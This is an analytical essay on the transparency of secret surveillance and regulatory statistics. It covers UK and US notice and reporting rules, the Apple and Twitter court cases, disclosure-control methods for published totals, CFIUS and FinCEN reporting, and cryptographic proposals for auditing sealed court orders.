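The Investigatory Powers Act replaced the old directions with powers that anyone can read about in the statute. One, the national security notice, orders a telecommunications company to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security. Another, the technical capability notice, orders a company to remain able to carry out future surveillance warrants, for example by keeping the ability to decrypt messages. A Judicial Commissioner must approve both. A third, the data retention notice, makes a company keep communications data for up to a year.

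The public still learns very little about how ministers use these notices. Leveson wrote that he could neither confirm nor deny that any national security notice had been issued, but he was satisfied that the Home Office and the intelligence agencies had suitable procedures for "any such notices". He explained what a technical capability notice is but did not say how many notices were in force, although the report gives an exact count of child informants. His discussion did not cover data retention notices. Officials may fear that even a total would help people guess which company had received a notice, because few companies are large enough to be likely candidates.

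Leveson disclosed one weakness in his oversight. Until October 2024, a national security or technical capability notice could evidently remain in force for years without a commissioner looking at it again. These notices now have to be renewed every two years, a change Leveson welcomed because notices whose details stayed the same "would not otherwise come to our attention".

Companies can ask the Home Secretary to review a notice, and the review involves a Judicial Commissioner and a group of experts called the Technical Advisory Board. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 surveillance journalism and encryption stories of 2025* revealed that the Home Office had failed to renew the board members' contracts, so the review may not have been available in practice.

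### What the Apple case made public

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when a court or minister orders it to. Apple withdrew the setting from British users and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. By law, a company needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that it has received a notice or what the notice requires.

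The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused, and on 7 April 2025 it revealed who the parties were and that the case was about technical capability notices, but not whether Apple had received one. Even this limited ruling had practical consequences. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim shortly afterwards, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal judges who later heard both cases.

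Leveson welcomed the April ruling because he thought the public needed an informed debate about such powers. He objected to journalists calling them a "backdoor", since a notice gives the authorities no data without separate authorisation. He is right about the law, but his point does not resolve the worry that a company which keeps the ability to decrypt its customers' data makes everyone's data less secure.

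In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Less than two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because of "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought another in July 2026. Throughout, the government argued that confirming the existence of a notice would damage national security.

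On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, write that this was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains that the tribunal must normally accept the Home Secretary's national security assessment unless it is irrational or legally flawed. But this deference depends on the judges being able to trust how officials prepared the assessment, and the evidence was poor. A government witness stated that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice, although newspapers had quoted Home Office sources confirming one. The Home Secretary said that an investigation had found no government source for the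 reports, but gave no details of it. She also produced no assessment that the April 2025 ruling had done any harm.

Keenan and Basri suggest that MI5's false evidence about Agent X contributed to this decision, because the High Court's judgment in that case had made judges more demanding when the government asks for secrecy. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice to Apple is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, with crucial parts of the hearing in private.

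## Do published figures help people evade monitoring?

In the Apple case, the British government argued that confirming a single notice would damage national security. American officials publish national totals for secret surveillance but limit what each company may reveal about the orders it receives, arguing that people would use company figures to find a service that isn't being monitored.

### The government's argument

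In 2013 Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo asked the FISA court to let them publish the number of surveillance demands they received. The Justice Department opposed the request, warning in its brief that the figures could drive terrorists to other providers (Reason, 2013).

Six weeks later, two government lawyers explained the objection to a Senate subcommittee. In *Joint Testimony of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, Litt and Wiegmann (2013) supported publishing national totals, which they thought would inform the public without undue risk. They opposed publishing detailed figures for each company, which they called "a roadmap for our adversaries".

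They argue that published figures can help a target evade surveillance even if he never discovers that he is being watched. Suppose a terrorist group is choosing between two messaging services. If one reports 400 FISA orders and the other reports none, the group has a good reason to choose the second. If that service later reports 15 orders, the group knows roughly when surveillance began there and that it should move again. Litt and Wiegmann told the senators that adversaries were already collecting this kind of information.

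Bress and VanDyke (2023), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, quote a fuller version of this argument from Jay Tabb, who led the FBI's National Security Branch. Tabb wrote that rises and falls in a company's figures would show how much attention the government was paying to its platform, and that separate figures for messages and for other records would show what the government was collecting there. The absence of one type of order could also suggest that the agencies were unable to collect that kind of information from the service.

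Tabb also argued that figures which seem harmless separately can be revealing together. If Twitter published exact numbers, other companies would almost certainly want to do the same, and adversaries could combine the figures into "a comprehensive picture".

ODNI's statistics show that the FISA court issued one pen register order in 2025, for a single foreign target. Nobody can tell from that total which phone or email company the target used. But if every large provider published its exact number of pen register orders and only one reported any, readers would know the target used that company. A foreign intelligence service with an officer in the United States who used the same company might then guess that its officer was the target.

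Officials could use the combination argument to withhold almost anything, since any fact might be the one an adversary is missing. The argument is more convincing when officials can say which other facts the adversary would need, as in the pen register example.

### Bands and delays

In 2013 the government let companies publish only a single range that combined demands from police forces and intelligence agencies. It allowed more detail in early 2014, and Congress put an expanded version into the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015. The rules are in section 1874 of Title 50. Under the text current in January 2024, reproduced by FindLaw, a company can choose one of four formats.

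| What the company reports | Width of each band | How often | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security letters, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data, with some of the last group divided by legal power | 1,000 | Twice a year | 180 days for FISA orders, none for letters |
| The same three categories, without the further division | 500 | Twice a year | 180 days for FISA orders, none for letters |
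| All letters and orders combined | 250 | Twice a year | None |
| All letters and orders combined | 100 | Once a year | One year |

A company that reports in narrower bands must give up the breakdown by type. To use the narrowest bands, it must also delay publication, so an order that arrives on the first day of a reporting year cannot appear in a report until about two years later.

In the two detailed formats, a company that receives its first FISA order for a platform or product must leave the order out of its reports for 540 days, which is longer than the usual delay. An updated version of an existing service does not count as a new one. The longer delay addresses the concern that a company's figures would show when surveillance of a service began. It does not apply to the combined formats, probably because readers cannot tell whether a combined total includes any FISA orders.

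The lowest band in every format starts at zero, so a company that has received one FISA order for content and no national security letters must report 0–499 for both in the second format. If the band started at one, an adversary would know that the government had demanded something.

The bands hide large changes and can exaggerate small ones. A company whose orders rise from 10 to 480 reports 0–499 both times. If its orders rise from 495 to 505, it reports 0–499 and then 500–999, and readers may suspect a surge. Twitter complained that the ranges forced it to mislead its users, and a company with three orders indeed cannot show in this format that it didn't receive 400. Section 1874 lets the government and a company agree on a different format, but the company cannot insist on one.

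### What Twitter wanted to publish

On 1 April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013 and asked which parts it could publish. Twitter wanted to give the exact numbers of national security letters and FISA orders, including any zeros. The draft also used narrower ranges than the government allowed, starting at 1–99 for separate categories and 1–24 for the combined total. It compared Twitter's figures with those of the five companies that had gone to the FISA court.

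The FBI replied five months later that the figures were classified. It would let Twitter say that surveillance affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users, but not give the percentage. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech.

The courts applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The government had to show that its restriction was narrowly tailored to protect a compelling interest. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Jefferson B. Sessions, III, et al* (2017), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California at first found that the government had failed this test. She wrote that it had presented no evidence "beyond a generalized explanation" that the figures would cause grave harm. After the government submitted more detailed classified statements, she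 changed her mind and accepted that even figures several years old could be dangerous.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her in March 2023. Judges Bress and VanDyke accepted that Twitter's figures would help adversaries decide which services to use or avoid. The court also held that the FBI could consider what would happen if other companies published similar figures. The majority said its analysis depended mainly on the classified evidence, which described the threats in much more detail. Judge VanDyke thought Tabb's public statement was enough, because courts must give significant weight to the government's factual judgments about national security. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the case record for *Twitter v. Garland* (2023).

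EFF called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous". One reason for unease is that the government refused to show the classified evidence to Twitter's lead lawyer, even after a favourable background check, so nobody on Twitter's side could challenge the evidence that decided the case. Judges who read it were convinced of the danger, which is some evidence that it is real, but the majority's public opinion does not describe anyone using published figures to escape surveillance.

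### The critics' replies

In *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston*, Bankston (2013) answered the government at the same Senate hearing as Litt and Wiegmann. He spoke for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group that had brought together a coalition, including Apple, Google and Twitter, to press for more detailed figures. He pointed out that US courts had for decades published statistics on criminal wiretaps, including the number of orders in each county, the crimes under investigation, the length and cost of the wiretaps, and how often they led to arrests. Since 2010, companies had also published figures on the demands they received from police. He said nobody had ever suggested that this information had tipped off a suspect or helped organised criminals evade the law.

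The comparison with wiretap statistics only partly rebuts the government's argument. Those statistics are divided by place and type of crime, so a criminal cannot use them to choose a phone company. Phone companies' own figures on police demands are a better comparison, because a criminal could use them to make that choice. But a foreign intelligence service is more likely than an ordinary criminal to study such reports for years.

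Bankston also noted that intelligence officials themselves named the services terrorists used. A month earlier Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, had mentioned Gmail, Facebook and Twitter in written testimony. His predecessor, Michael Hayden, had called Gmail the preferred email provider of terrorists worldwide. Bankston concluded that anyone with reason to worry already assumed the government watched every service to some extent.

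That argument is convincing for Gmail, but less so for a small or new service. Few people would learn anything from a report that Google had received FISA orders, but a report of a first order to an obscure messaging company would be news to its users. Some of them might have chosen the service because they thought the agencies could not reach it.

Bankston observed that companies that had received no secret demands were already free to say so. Apple had just announced that it had never received an order under the business records power. But if a company repeats such a statement every year and then stops, readers will suspect that it has received an order.

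Bankston's strongest point was that withholding company figures could hide mass collection. The national figures ODNI was planning would have shown about 300 targets for the telephone records programme in 2012, when the NSA was collecting practically everyone's records. Company figures could have exposed the difference. Bankston also thought agencies would hesitate to demand the records of millions of people if they knew the number would appear in a company's next report.

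The bill he supported would have let companies publish the number of users whose information they had handed over. In section 1874, Congress instead let companies report only how many "customer selectors", such as email addresses, the government targeted. If a single order with a few selectors produced the records of a million people, the company could still report 0–499.

#### National totals since 2014

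ODNI has published national totals since 2014, and the majority opinion in Twitter's case mentions no harm from them. Congress required more figures in 2018 and again in 2024, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Officials who thought the totals were helping adversaries could have argued on either occasion for publishing fewer figures.

This evidence is indirect and can't prove that the totals have done no damage. Such harm is hard to observe, because a target who switches to a safer service disappears from view. An agency that did notice it would probably classify what it knew.

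### What an evader could do with each figure

A national total is of very little use to someone trying to evade monitoring. Someone who learns how many targets Section 702 had cannot tell whether he is one of them or which service would be safer. The exception is a very small total for a narrow power. For example, ODNI has identified no orders under the business records power for newer investigations, so a reader could conclude that the FBI is not using this power to get hotel records, although it may be getting them in other ways.

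Totals by company are more useful to people evading monitoring because changing provider is often easy. A customer who rents computing power could likewise use figures on requests for records to move to a cloud provider that had received none.

Thresholds are different because the government usually has to publish them. A company cannot obey a duty to report projects above a certain size unless it knows the size, but an evader who knows it can stay just below the limit. For example, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid a report, which is itself a crime. Officials can reduce the problem by adding related transactions together. They can also keep secret what triggers an investigation, such as a certain pattern of smaller deposits, because companies don't need to know this to comply.

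Details of detection methods are probably the most dangerous to publish. An evader who learns what inspectors look for can design around it until the inspectors change their method. Statistics can also accidentally reveal methods. If a regulator reported that all its cases in five years had come from employees' tip-offs and none from electricity records, evaders would worry less about being caught through their electricity use. ODNI has avoided this risk by keeping classified the surveillance technique that the FISA court refused to approve in January 2025.

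### Inspection rates: an illustration

In an invented example, a regulator oversees 400 sites and each year inspects 40 of them, chosen at random. Each site has a 10% chance of inspection in any one year and a 90% chance of avoiding it. If the regulator makes a fresh random choice every year, a site's chance of avoiding inspection for three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

An inspection may also miss a violation. If inspectors find only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the yearly chance of detection falls to 5%, and an evader has an 86% chance of escaping detection for three years.

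Publishing the 10% rate would deter operators who had thought it was lower and encourage those who had thought it was higher. Whether publication helps the regulator also depends on the penalty. Suppose inspections find every violation and operators care only about money. If the fine is 20 times what an operator gains from a year of evasion, the expected fine at a 10% rate is twice the gain. An operator who had guessed 2% would have expected to profit from evasion, but will now comply. If the fine is only five times the gain, the expected fine is half the gain, so evasion is profitable. An operator who had guessed 30% would have complied, but now has a reason to evade.

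A regulator therefore has good reason to publish its rate if its inspections and fines are strong enough to deter evasion. If they are too weak, it has a reason to hide the rate, but then the public and the legislature can't notice the weakness and fix it. In practice, operators differ in what they gain from evasion and what they believe, so publishing the rate would probably deter some and encourage others.

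More detailed figures can help an evader choose a site that is less likely to be inspected. Suppose the regulator also reveals that 30 of its inspections were at the 100 largest sites and 10 were at the other 300. The overall rate is still 10% a year, but a large site has a 30% chance of inspection each year and a 34% chance of avoiding inspection for three years. A smaller site has about a 3% chance of inspection each year and a 90% chance of avoiding it for three years.

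The timing of publication also matters. If the regulator always carries out 40 inspections a year and publishes a running count, an operator who sees the count reach 40 in October knows that no inspector will come before January. Publishing the total after the year ends avoids this problem. The regulator must also choose sites at random. If it never returns to a site until it has visited all the others, an operator who has just been inspected can expect nine years without another inspection.

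### Names, detail and timing

Most of the risk in surveillance statistics comes from linking them to a named provider, because people can then use them to choose one service over another. Removing the name is not always enough. Even without names, the breakdown of inspections by size shows an evader which sizes are inspected least.

Delaying publication works best for information that soon goes out of date, such as whether inspectors have finished for the year or surveillance of a new service has just begun. It does much less to hide a lasting weakness. If the agencies cannot collect messages from a particular service, a two-year-old figure that reveals this can help people evade monitoring for as long as the weakness remains. Officials need to combine such figures across providers or report them in wider bands.

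## When does a total reveal one company's figures?

Leaving company names out of a statistic protects the companies only if nobody can work out their figures from the total. With business statistics, someone often can, because a region or industry may have only three or four large firms. Statistical agencies have therefore developed methods, known as disclosure control, for deciding which totals they can safely publish.

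### Subtracting one's own figure

The simplest way to work out a company's figures is to subtract the other companies' figures from a published total. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), uses mining companies as an example. If a region has one mining company, the region's total turnover is that company's turnover. If it has two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to get the other's exactly. If it has four, three of them would have to pool their figures to find the fourth's, which is unlikely, but a financial adviser who worked for all three could do it alone. Even if there are 51 companies, when one accounts for 99% of turnover, the total is almost the same as that company's figure.

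The most likely attacker is a competitor, who knows which firms are in the market and exactly how much it contributed to the total itself. Agencies have a practical reason to worry about this as well as a legal one, because a company that expects its rivals to discover its figures may refuse to answer the next survey or, if it has to answer, give inaccurate numbers.

### Three tests for a safe total

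The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors, usually three. With only two, each company could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's exactly. A higher minimum seldom helps much. If 99 of the 100 companies in a total are listed on the stock market and already publish the same figures, anyone can subtract them to find the hundredth. A minimum of 101 would block that total, but no agency could require so many contributors for every total.

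Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if its *n* largest contributors account for more than *k*% of it. An agency that withholds a total only when one company has more than 90% of it can still publish totals that let the second-largest company closely estimate the largest company's figure. In sdcTools' example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest share is only 50%, so the agency would publish the total, but the second-largest company could subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

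The p% rule is designed for this attacker. If *T* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, the total is unsafe when

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's contribution by subtracting its own from the total, which gives *T* − *x*₂. This estimate is too high by the combined contributions of the other firms. If those contributions add up to less than *p*% of the largest firm's, the estimate is too accurate and the agency should not publish the total.

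Here are two invented industries, with *p* set at 10.

| | Balanced industry | Concentrated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 62, 34, 2, 1, 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Total minus the two largest | 20 | 4 |
| 10% of the largest | 5 | 6.2 |
| Second firm's estimate of the largest | 70 | 66 |
| Error in that estimate | 40% | 6.5% |
| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

In both cases, the public would see a total of 100 from five firms. Both totals pass the minimum-number test and the 90% dominance rule for a single firm, but only one passes the p% rule.

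A dominance rule for the two largest firms combined would also catch the concentrated industry, but it can block totals unnecessarily. Suppose the total is 110,000 and the two largest contributions are 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm's estimate of the largest contribution is 15.4% too high, so the total is safe at a *p* of 10. But the corresponding two-firm dominance rule has a limit of 90.9%, and the agency would have to withhold the total because the two firms account for 92.7% of it. sdcTools therefore recommends the p% rule. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guide for Ireland's statistics office, includes all three tests.

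### What the tests assume

The balanced industry is safe only if the second firm knows nothing about the three smallest. If the second firm can estimate their combined contribution of 20 to within 10%, perhaps from their public accounts, it knows that they contributed between 18 and 22, and therefore that the largest firm contributed between 48 and 52. Agencies can use a stricter version of the p% rule that accounts for such knowledge, but they have to guess how much rivals know.

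Ownership can also change the result. If the firm that contributed 30 also owned the firms that contributed 10 and 6, the contributions would be 50, 46 and 4. Subtracting the two largest would leave 4, which is below the limit of 5. Agencies therefore need to combine all of a company's branches and subsidiaries before running the test.

sdcTools considers it essential to keep the value of *p* secret. If the second firm in the balanced industry knew that *p* was 10, it could learn something from the decision to publish. The smaller firms must have contributed at least a tenth as much as the largest, so the 70 left after it subtracts its own figure must be at least 1.1 times the largest contribution. That lowers its upper limit for the largest firm from 70 to 63.6. Disclosure control is thus one of the few areas where a publisher has a good reason to explain its method in general but withhold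 a detail.

Companies can also agree to publication. If the largest firm in the concentrated industry consented, the agency would only need to protect the others. The largest firm could estimate the second-largest firm's figure at 38, almost 12% above the true figure of 34, so the total would pass at a *p* of 10. The agency could then publish a total that it would otherwise have to withhold, but this would expose the firm that agreed.

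### When two safe totals are unsafe together

A total that passes every test can still expose a company when readers compare it with another total. Suppose a sixth firm joins the balanced industry next year and contributes 12, while the others report the same figures. Each total, 100 and 112, is safe on its own, but the difference between them is the new firm's exact figure. In practice the other firms' figures would change too, making the estimate less accurate. A rival that followed their announcements could still correct for some of the change.

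Publishing a change can also reveal a total that an agency withheld earlier. If the agency withheld last year's total but published this year's total and the change between them, anyone could calculate last year's total. Under the rules in *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a US federal working paper, an agency that withheld the total for either year must also withhold the change.

Subtotals create the same problem within a single table. sdcTools gives the example of an industry that produces €56,600 million in three branches, one of which is too concentrated to publish. If the agency publishes the total and the figures for the other two branches, 47,600 and 8,002, readers can subtract them from the total to find the missing 998. The agency must therefore also withhold either the total or a second branch's figure, even if that figure would be safe to publish by itself. Statisticians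 call this secondary suppression.

Even when an agency hides extra numbers, readers can sometimes work out a narrow range for a hidden one. In another sdcTools example, the agency withholds four numbers in two rows and two columns. The hidden numbers add up to 7 in the top row, 3 in the bottom row, 6 in the left column and 4 in the right column. The top-left number cannot be more than 6, and it cannot be less than 3 because the number below it is at most 3. Agencies therefore calculate the possible range for each hidden number, and hide more numbers if the range is too narrow.

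### Rounding, merging and waiting

Withholding numbers is the most popular way to protect business statistics, but it leaves gaps. An agency can instead publish a less precise total. If it rounded the concentrated industry's total to the nearest 10, the published 100 could mean anything from 95 to 105, and the second firm would know only that the largest contributed no more than 71. That is about 15% above the true figure, enough to satisfy the p% rule. But the second firm's best guess would still be 66, so rounding reduces the firm's certainty more than the accuracy of its guess. Reporting bands, such as those in American surveillance law, work the same way with wider ranges.

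Merging categories keeps the number exact but makes it less specific. The two invented industries have a combined total of 200, and subtracting the two largest contributions, 62 and 50, leaves 88, which is far above the limit. However, readers no longer get a total for each industry, and the agency must not publish the balanced industry's total separately, because readers could subtract it from 200 to find the other industry's total.

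Delaying publication does not make an estimate less accurate, so, as with surveillance figures, it helps only when the information soon goes out of date.

### Why random noise fails with five firms

Differential privacy is a more recent approach, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census. The agency adds a random number, or noise, to each figure before publishing it. The noise must be large enough that no single contributor can have much effect on the published figures.

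The exact definition compares two sets of data that differ only in one contributor's figure. Any published result must be at most *e*^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. The agency chooses ε (epsilon), and *e* is about 2.718, so if ε is 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Unlike the p% rule, this guarantee does not depend on guessing what an attacker already knows.

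The amount of noise depends on how much one contributor could change the figure. One person changes a count of people by one, but one firm could change a sum of company figures by as much as the largest amount that any firm might report. Suppose the agency assumes that no firm in the balanced industry can report more than 60, and sets ε at 1. With the standard type of noise, the published total would miss the true figure of 100 by more than 41 about half the time, and would be negative about 9% of the time.

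With 5,000 firms of the same average size, the total would be 100,000, and the same noise would typically change it by less than 0.1%. For five firms, the agency could reduce the noise to a tenth by setting ε at 10, but the guarantee would be very weak, because a result could then be 22,000 times as likely with one set of data as with the other. Publishing a new total every year also weakens the protection, because readers can average out the noise if the true figures stay similar.

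### Foreign investment reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign investments in American companies and property for risks to national security. The law requires it to keep the information it receives from the parties confidential, including the fact that they have filed. Even so, CFIUS (2026) published a detailed report in August on its work in 2025, when it dealt with 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations.

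CFIUS's statistics on these filings are mostly counts, so readers cannot subtract one deal's value from a total. The dollar totals it does give, in a study of investors from countries that boycott Israel, use values that were already public. CFIUS also limits the detail in its table of which countries invested in which industries, which combines three years and divides the whole economy into four sectors.

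These precautions are weaker than they look, because the report also prints counts of one, and readers can combine its tables. One table shows a single notice from a Jordanian investor in 2025 and none in the previous two years. The table of industries puts Jordan's only notice in finance, information and services. A list of 2025 deals involving critical technology includes one from Jordan, which must be the deal in the notice because Jordan had no declarations. So the notice CFIUS handled in 2025 was for a Jordanian investor buying into a critical technology company in that sector.

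This does not name either company, but someone who had heard of such a deal could now be fairly confident that the parties had filed, which the committee is supposed to keep secret. Some doubt remains because a single deal can count under several countries, and the report gives no evidence that anyone has used the tables this way. A rule requiring at least three filings behind each published count would have prevented this inference.

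Combining three years also protects less when the report comes out annually. If the next edition covers 2024 to 2026, subtracting the 2023 to 2025 total from the new one gives the 2026 figure minus the 2023 figure. For a country with no notices in 2023, such as Jordan, the result is the exact 2026 figure for each sector.

CFIUS is open about much of its enforcement. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions meant to reduce security risks, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. It found thousands of unreported deals that might have needed a review. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The committee lists the sources of its leads, such as public tips, media reports and commercial databases, but not how many leads came from each, which avoids showing evaders which source is most likely to expose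 them.

The committee's reporting is weakest on broken agreements. The committee writes that many instances of noncompliance do not lead to a penalty, but it does not publish the number of instances. With 234 agreements, that total would reveal little about any one company, and without it outsiders cannot judge how strict the committee is.

### Reports of suspicious transactions

American banks, casinos and other businesses file confidential reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect a transaction involves crime. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received 4.8 million of these suspicious activity reports that year. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send it reports of various kinds, so a rounded national total reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

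The risk is greater when FinCEN divides the total by type of business. It puts several types into an "other" category, including operators of credit card systems and government-sponsored housing lenders. Both types include only a few companies, so separate totals could have revealed individual companies' figures. FinCEN does not explain why it merged them, and it may only have wanted to keep the chart readable.

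In a separate analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling, FinCEN found that money services businesses, such as companies that transfer cash abroad, had filed about 97% of them. If one large company had filed nearly all of these, the figure for this whole type of business would be close to that company's own figure. Readers cannot check this because the summary does not give the number of firms involved.

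FinCEN's figures on record requests are more informative than most, but they don't identify any particular bank. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, police and other investigators can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts or transactions for a suspect. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 of these requests from 114 agencies, concerning 6,883 subjects, and institutions reported 64,259 matches. Of the requests, 58 concerned terrorism and the rest money laundering. These totals show how often investigators used the power, how many suspects they looked for and how often they found something.

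FinCEN also publishes some evidence of whether the reports are useful, while the American surveillance statistics include none. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had a report linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report. The smaller figure is better evidence that the reports uncover crime, because businesses also file more than 20 million routine reports of large cash transactions a year, and many suspects will appear in some of them by chance.

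Confidentiality ends when FinCEN punishes a company. FinCEN names the three businesses it fined in fiscal year 2025, including TD Bank, and reports that the penalties totaled more than $1.3 billion.

### Energy surveys and data centres

Worries about commercial secrets have already helped to stop a survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy. In February 2024, EIA began asking cryptocurrency miners about their electricity use under an emergency authorisation. The Texas Blockchain Council sued, arguing that EIA had skipped a full review and that some questions asked for proprietary data. Utility Dive reported that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any data it had collected. That left EIA with a preliminary estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

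EIA has been more cautious with data centres. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres (EIA, 2026). The topics included electricity consumption, cooling and servers. The following month EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

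On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey of every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and would publish their answers only as aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. EIA's notice does not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

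With 1,400 respondents, a national total should not reveal any one company's figures unless a few owners account for most of it. Totals by state or by size would be harder to protect, because one company may own many of the largest sites. A state total covering ten data centres would pass a minimum-number test, but if eight of them belonged to one company and two to another, each company could subtract its own electricity use from the total to find the other's.

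## Can outsiders check a total without seeing the records?

Nobody outside the government can recount ODNI's totals, because the records behind them are secret. Readers have to trust the officials who do the counting, and if an agency left out a tenth of its searches, readers couldn't tell from the published number. Cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have proposed ways for outsiders to check some claims about secret records without reading them.

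*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses an especially hard case, in which even the rules may be secret. Its system would let anyone check that an agency's hidden records comply with a hidden rule, and would stop the agency from back-dating an entry. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies similar tools to criminal investigations in which police present a technology company with a court order for a suspect's data. Judges often seal these orders, keeping them secret for a time, and then forget to unseal them.

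### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes the content of a document without revealing it. In the 2018 prototype, a computer combines the document with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a standard formula that turns any text into a short code. Readers can't learn anything useful about the document from the code. If a judge publishes the code of a sealed order today and releases the order and the random number in two years, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the codes match. The judge can't substitute a different order, because finding one with the same code is practically impossible. Without the random number, a suspect could run the formula on likely versions of an order against him and look for a match.

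Judges, police and companies would post their commitments on a public ledger. Anyone could read the ledger, but only these three groups could add entries, and nobody could edit or delete one. A commitment posted in March would therefore show that the document existed in March.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a friend tells a colour-blind man that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who could see no difference would have about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, although he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

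Each proof in the 2018 design is a short piece of data that anyone can check later, without such a conversation. Police could use one to show that the email address in their request to a company matches the one in a judge's order, while keeping the address secret.

### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a total without revealing their own figures. Suppose three cloud providers want to publish how many record requests they received altogether, and their numbers are 12, 30 and 7. Each provider splits its number into three shares. It picks two shares at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum are its number. Provider A, for example, splits 12 into 57, 81 and 74, which add up to 212. It keeps 57, sends 81 to B and sends 74 to C.

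| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's shares | 57 | 81 | 74 | 212 | 12 |
| B's shares | 22 | 95 | 13 | 130 | 30 |
| C's shares | 68 | 40 | 99 | 207 | 07 |
| Column total | 147 | 216 | 186 | | |
| Last two digits, published | 47 | 16 | 86 | 149 | 49 |

Each provider adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The published results add up to 149, whose last two digits, 49, are the true total. B has seen only one of A's shares, 81, which is equally consistent with A's number being anything from 0 to 99. This version works only for totals below 100, so real systems use much larger numbers.

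The method hides the inputs, but someone who knows some of them could still subtract them from the total to learn about the rest, so the total still has to pass the usual disclosure control tests. The method also does not check the inputs. If A entered 2 instead of 12, the total would be 39 and nobody would notice.

### From a judge's order to a published total

The 2018 design, which MIT News calls AUDIT, adds a public entry at each stage of an investigation. When a judge approves an order for a suspect's emails, the judge posts a commitment to the order and the date the seal expires. The judge can also post a cover sheet with general information, such as the type of data and the suspected crime. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had already proposed publishing such sheets on paper.

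The police send the order to the company and post a commitment to their request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company checks the judge's signature and the police commitment before it hands over the data. It then posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that the order covered all of it. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and compare it with the original commitment.

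These steps would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

For the statistics, each judge counts, say, the orders for Google data in the past six months, splits the number into shares, and sends one share to each of twelve federal appeals courts. The courts' computers jointly calculate and publish the national total. Nobody can reconstruct a judge's figure from the shares unless all twelve courts' computers are compromised.

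In an area with little crime, a new commitment from the local judge on the ledger might be enough to warn a gang. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could post anonymously as members of a larger group of courts. Police could likewise prove that a request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying which one, though the proof would be slower.

### How fast the prototype ran

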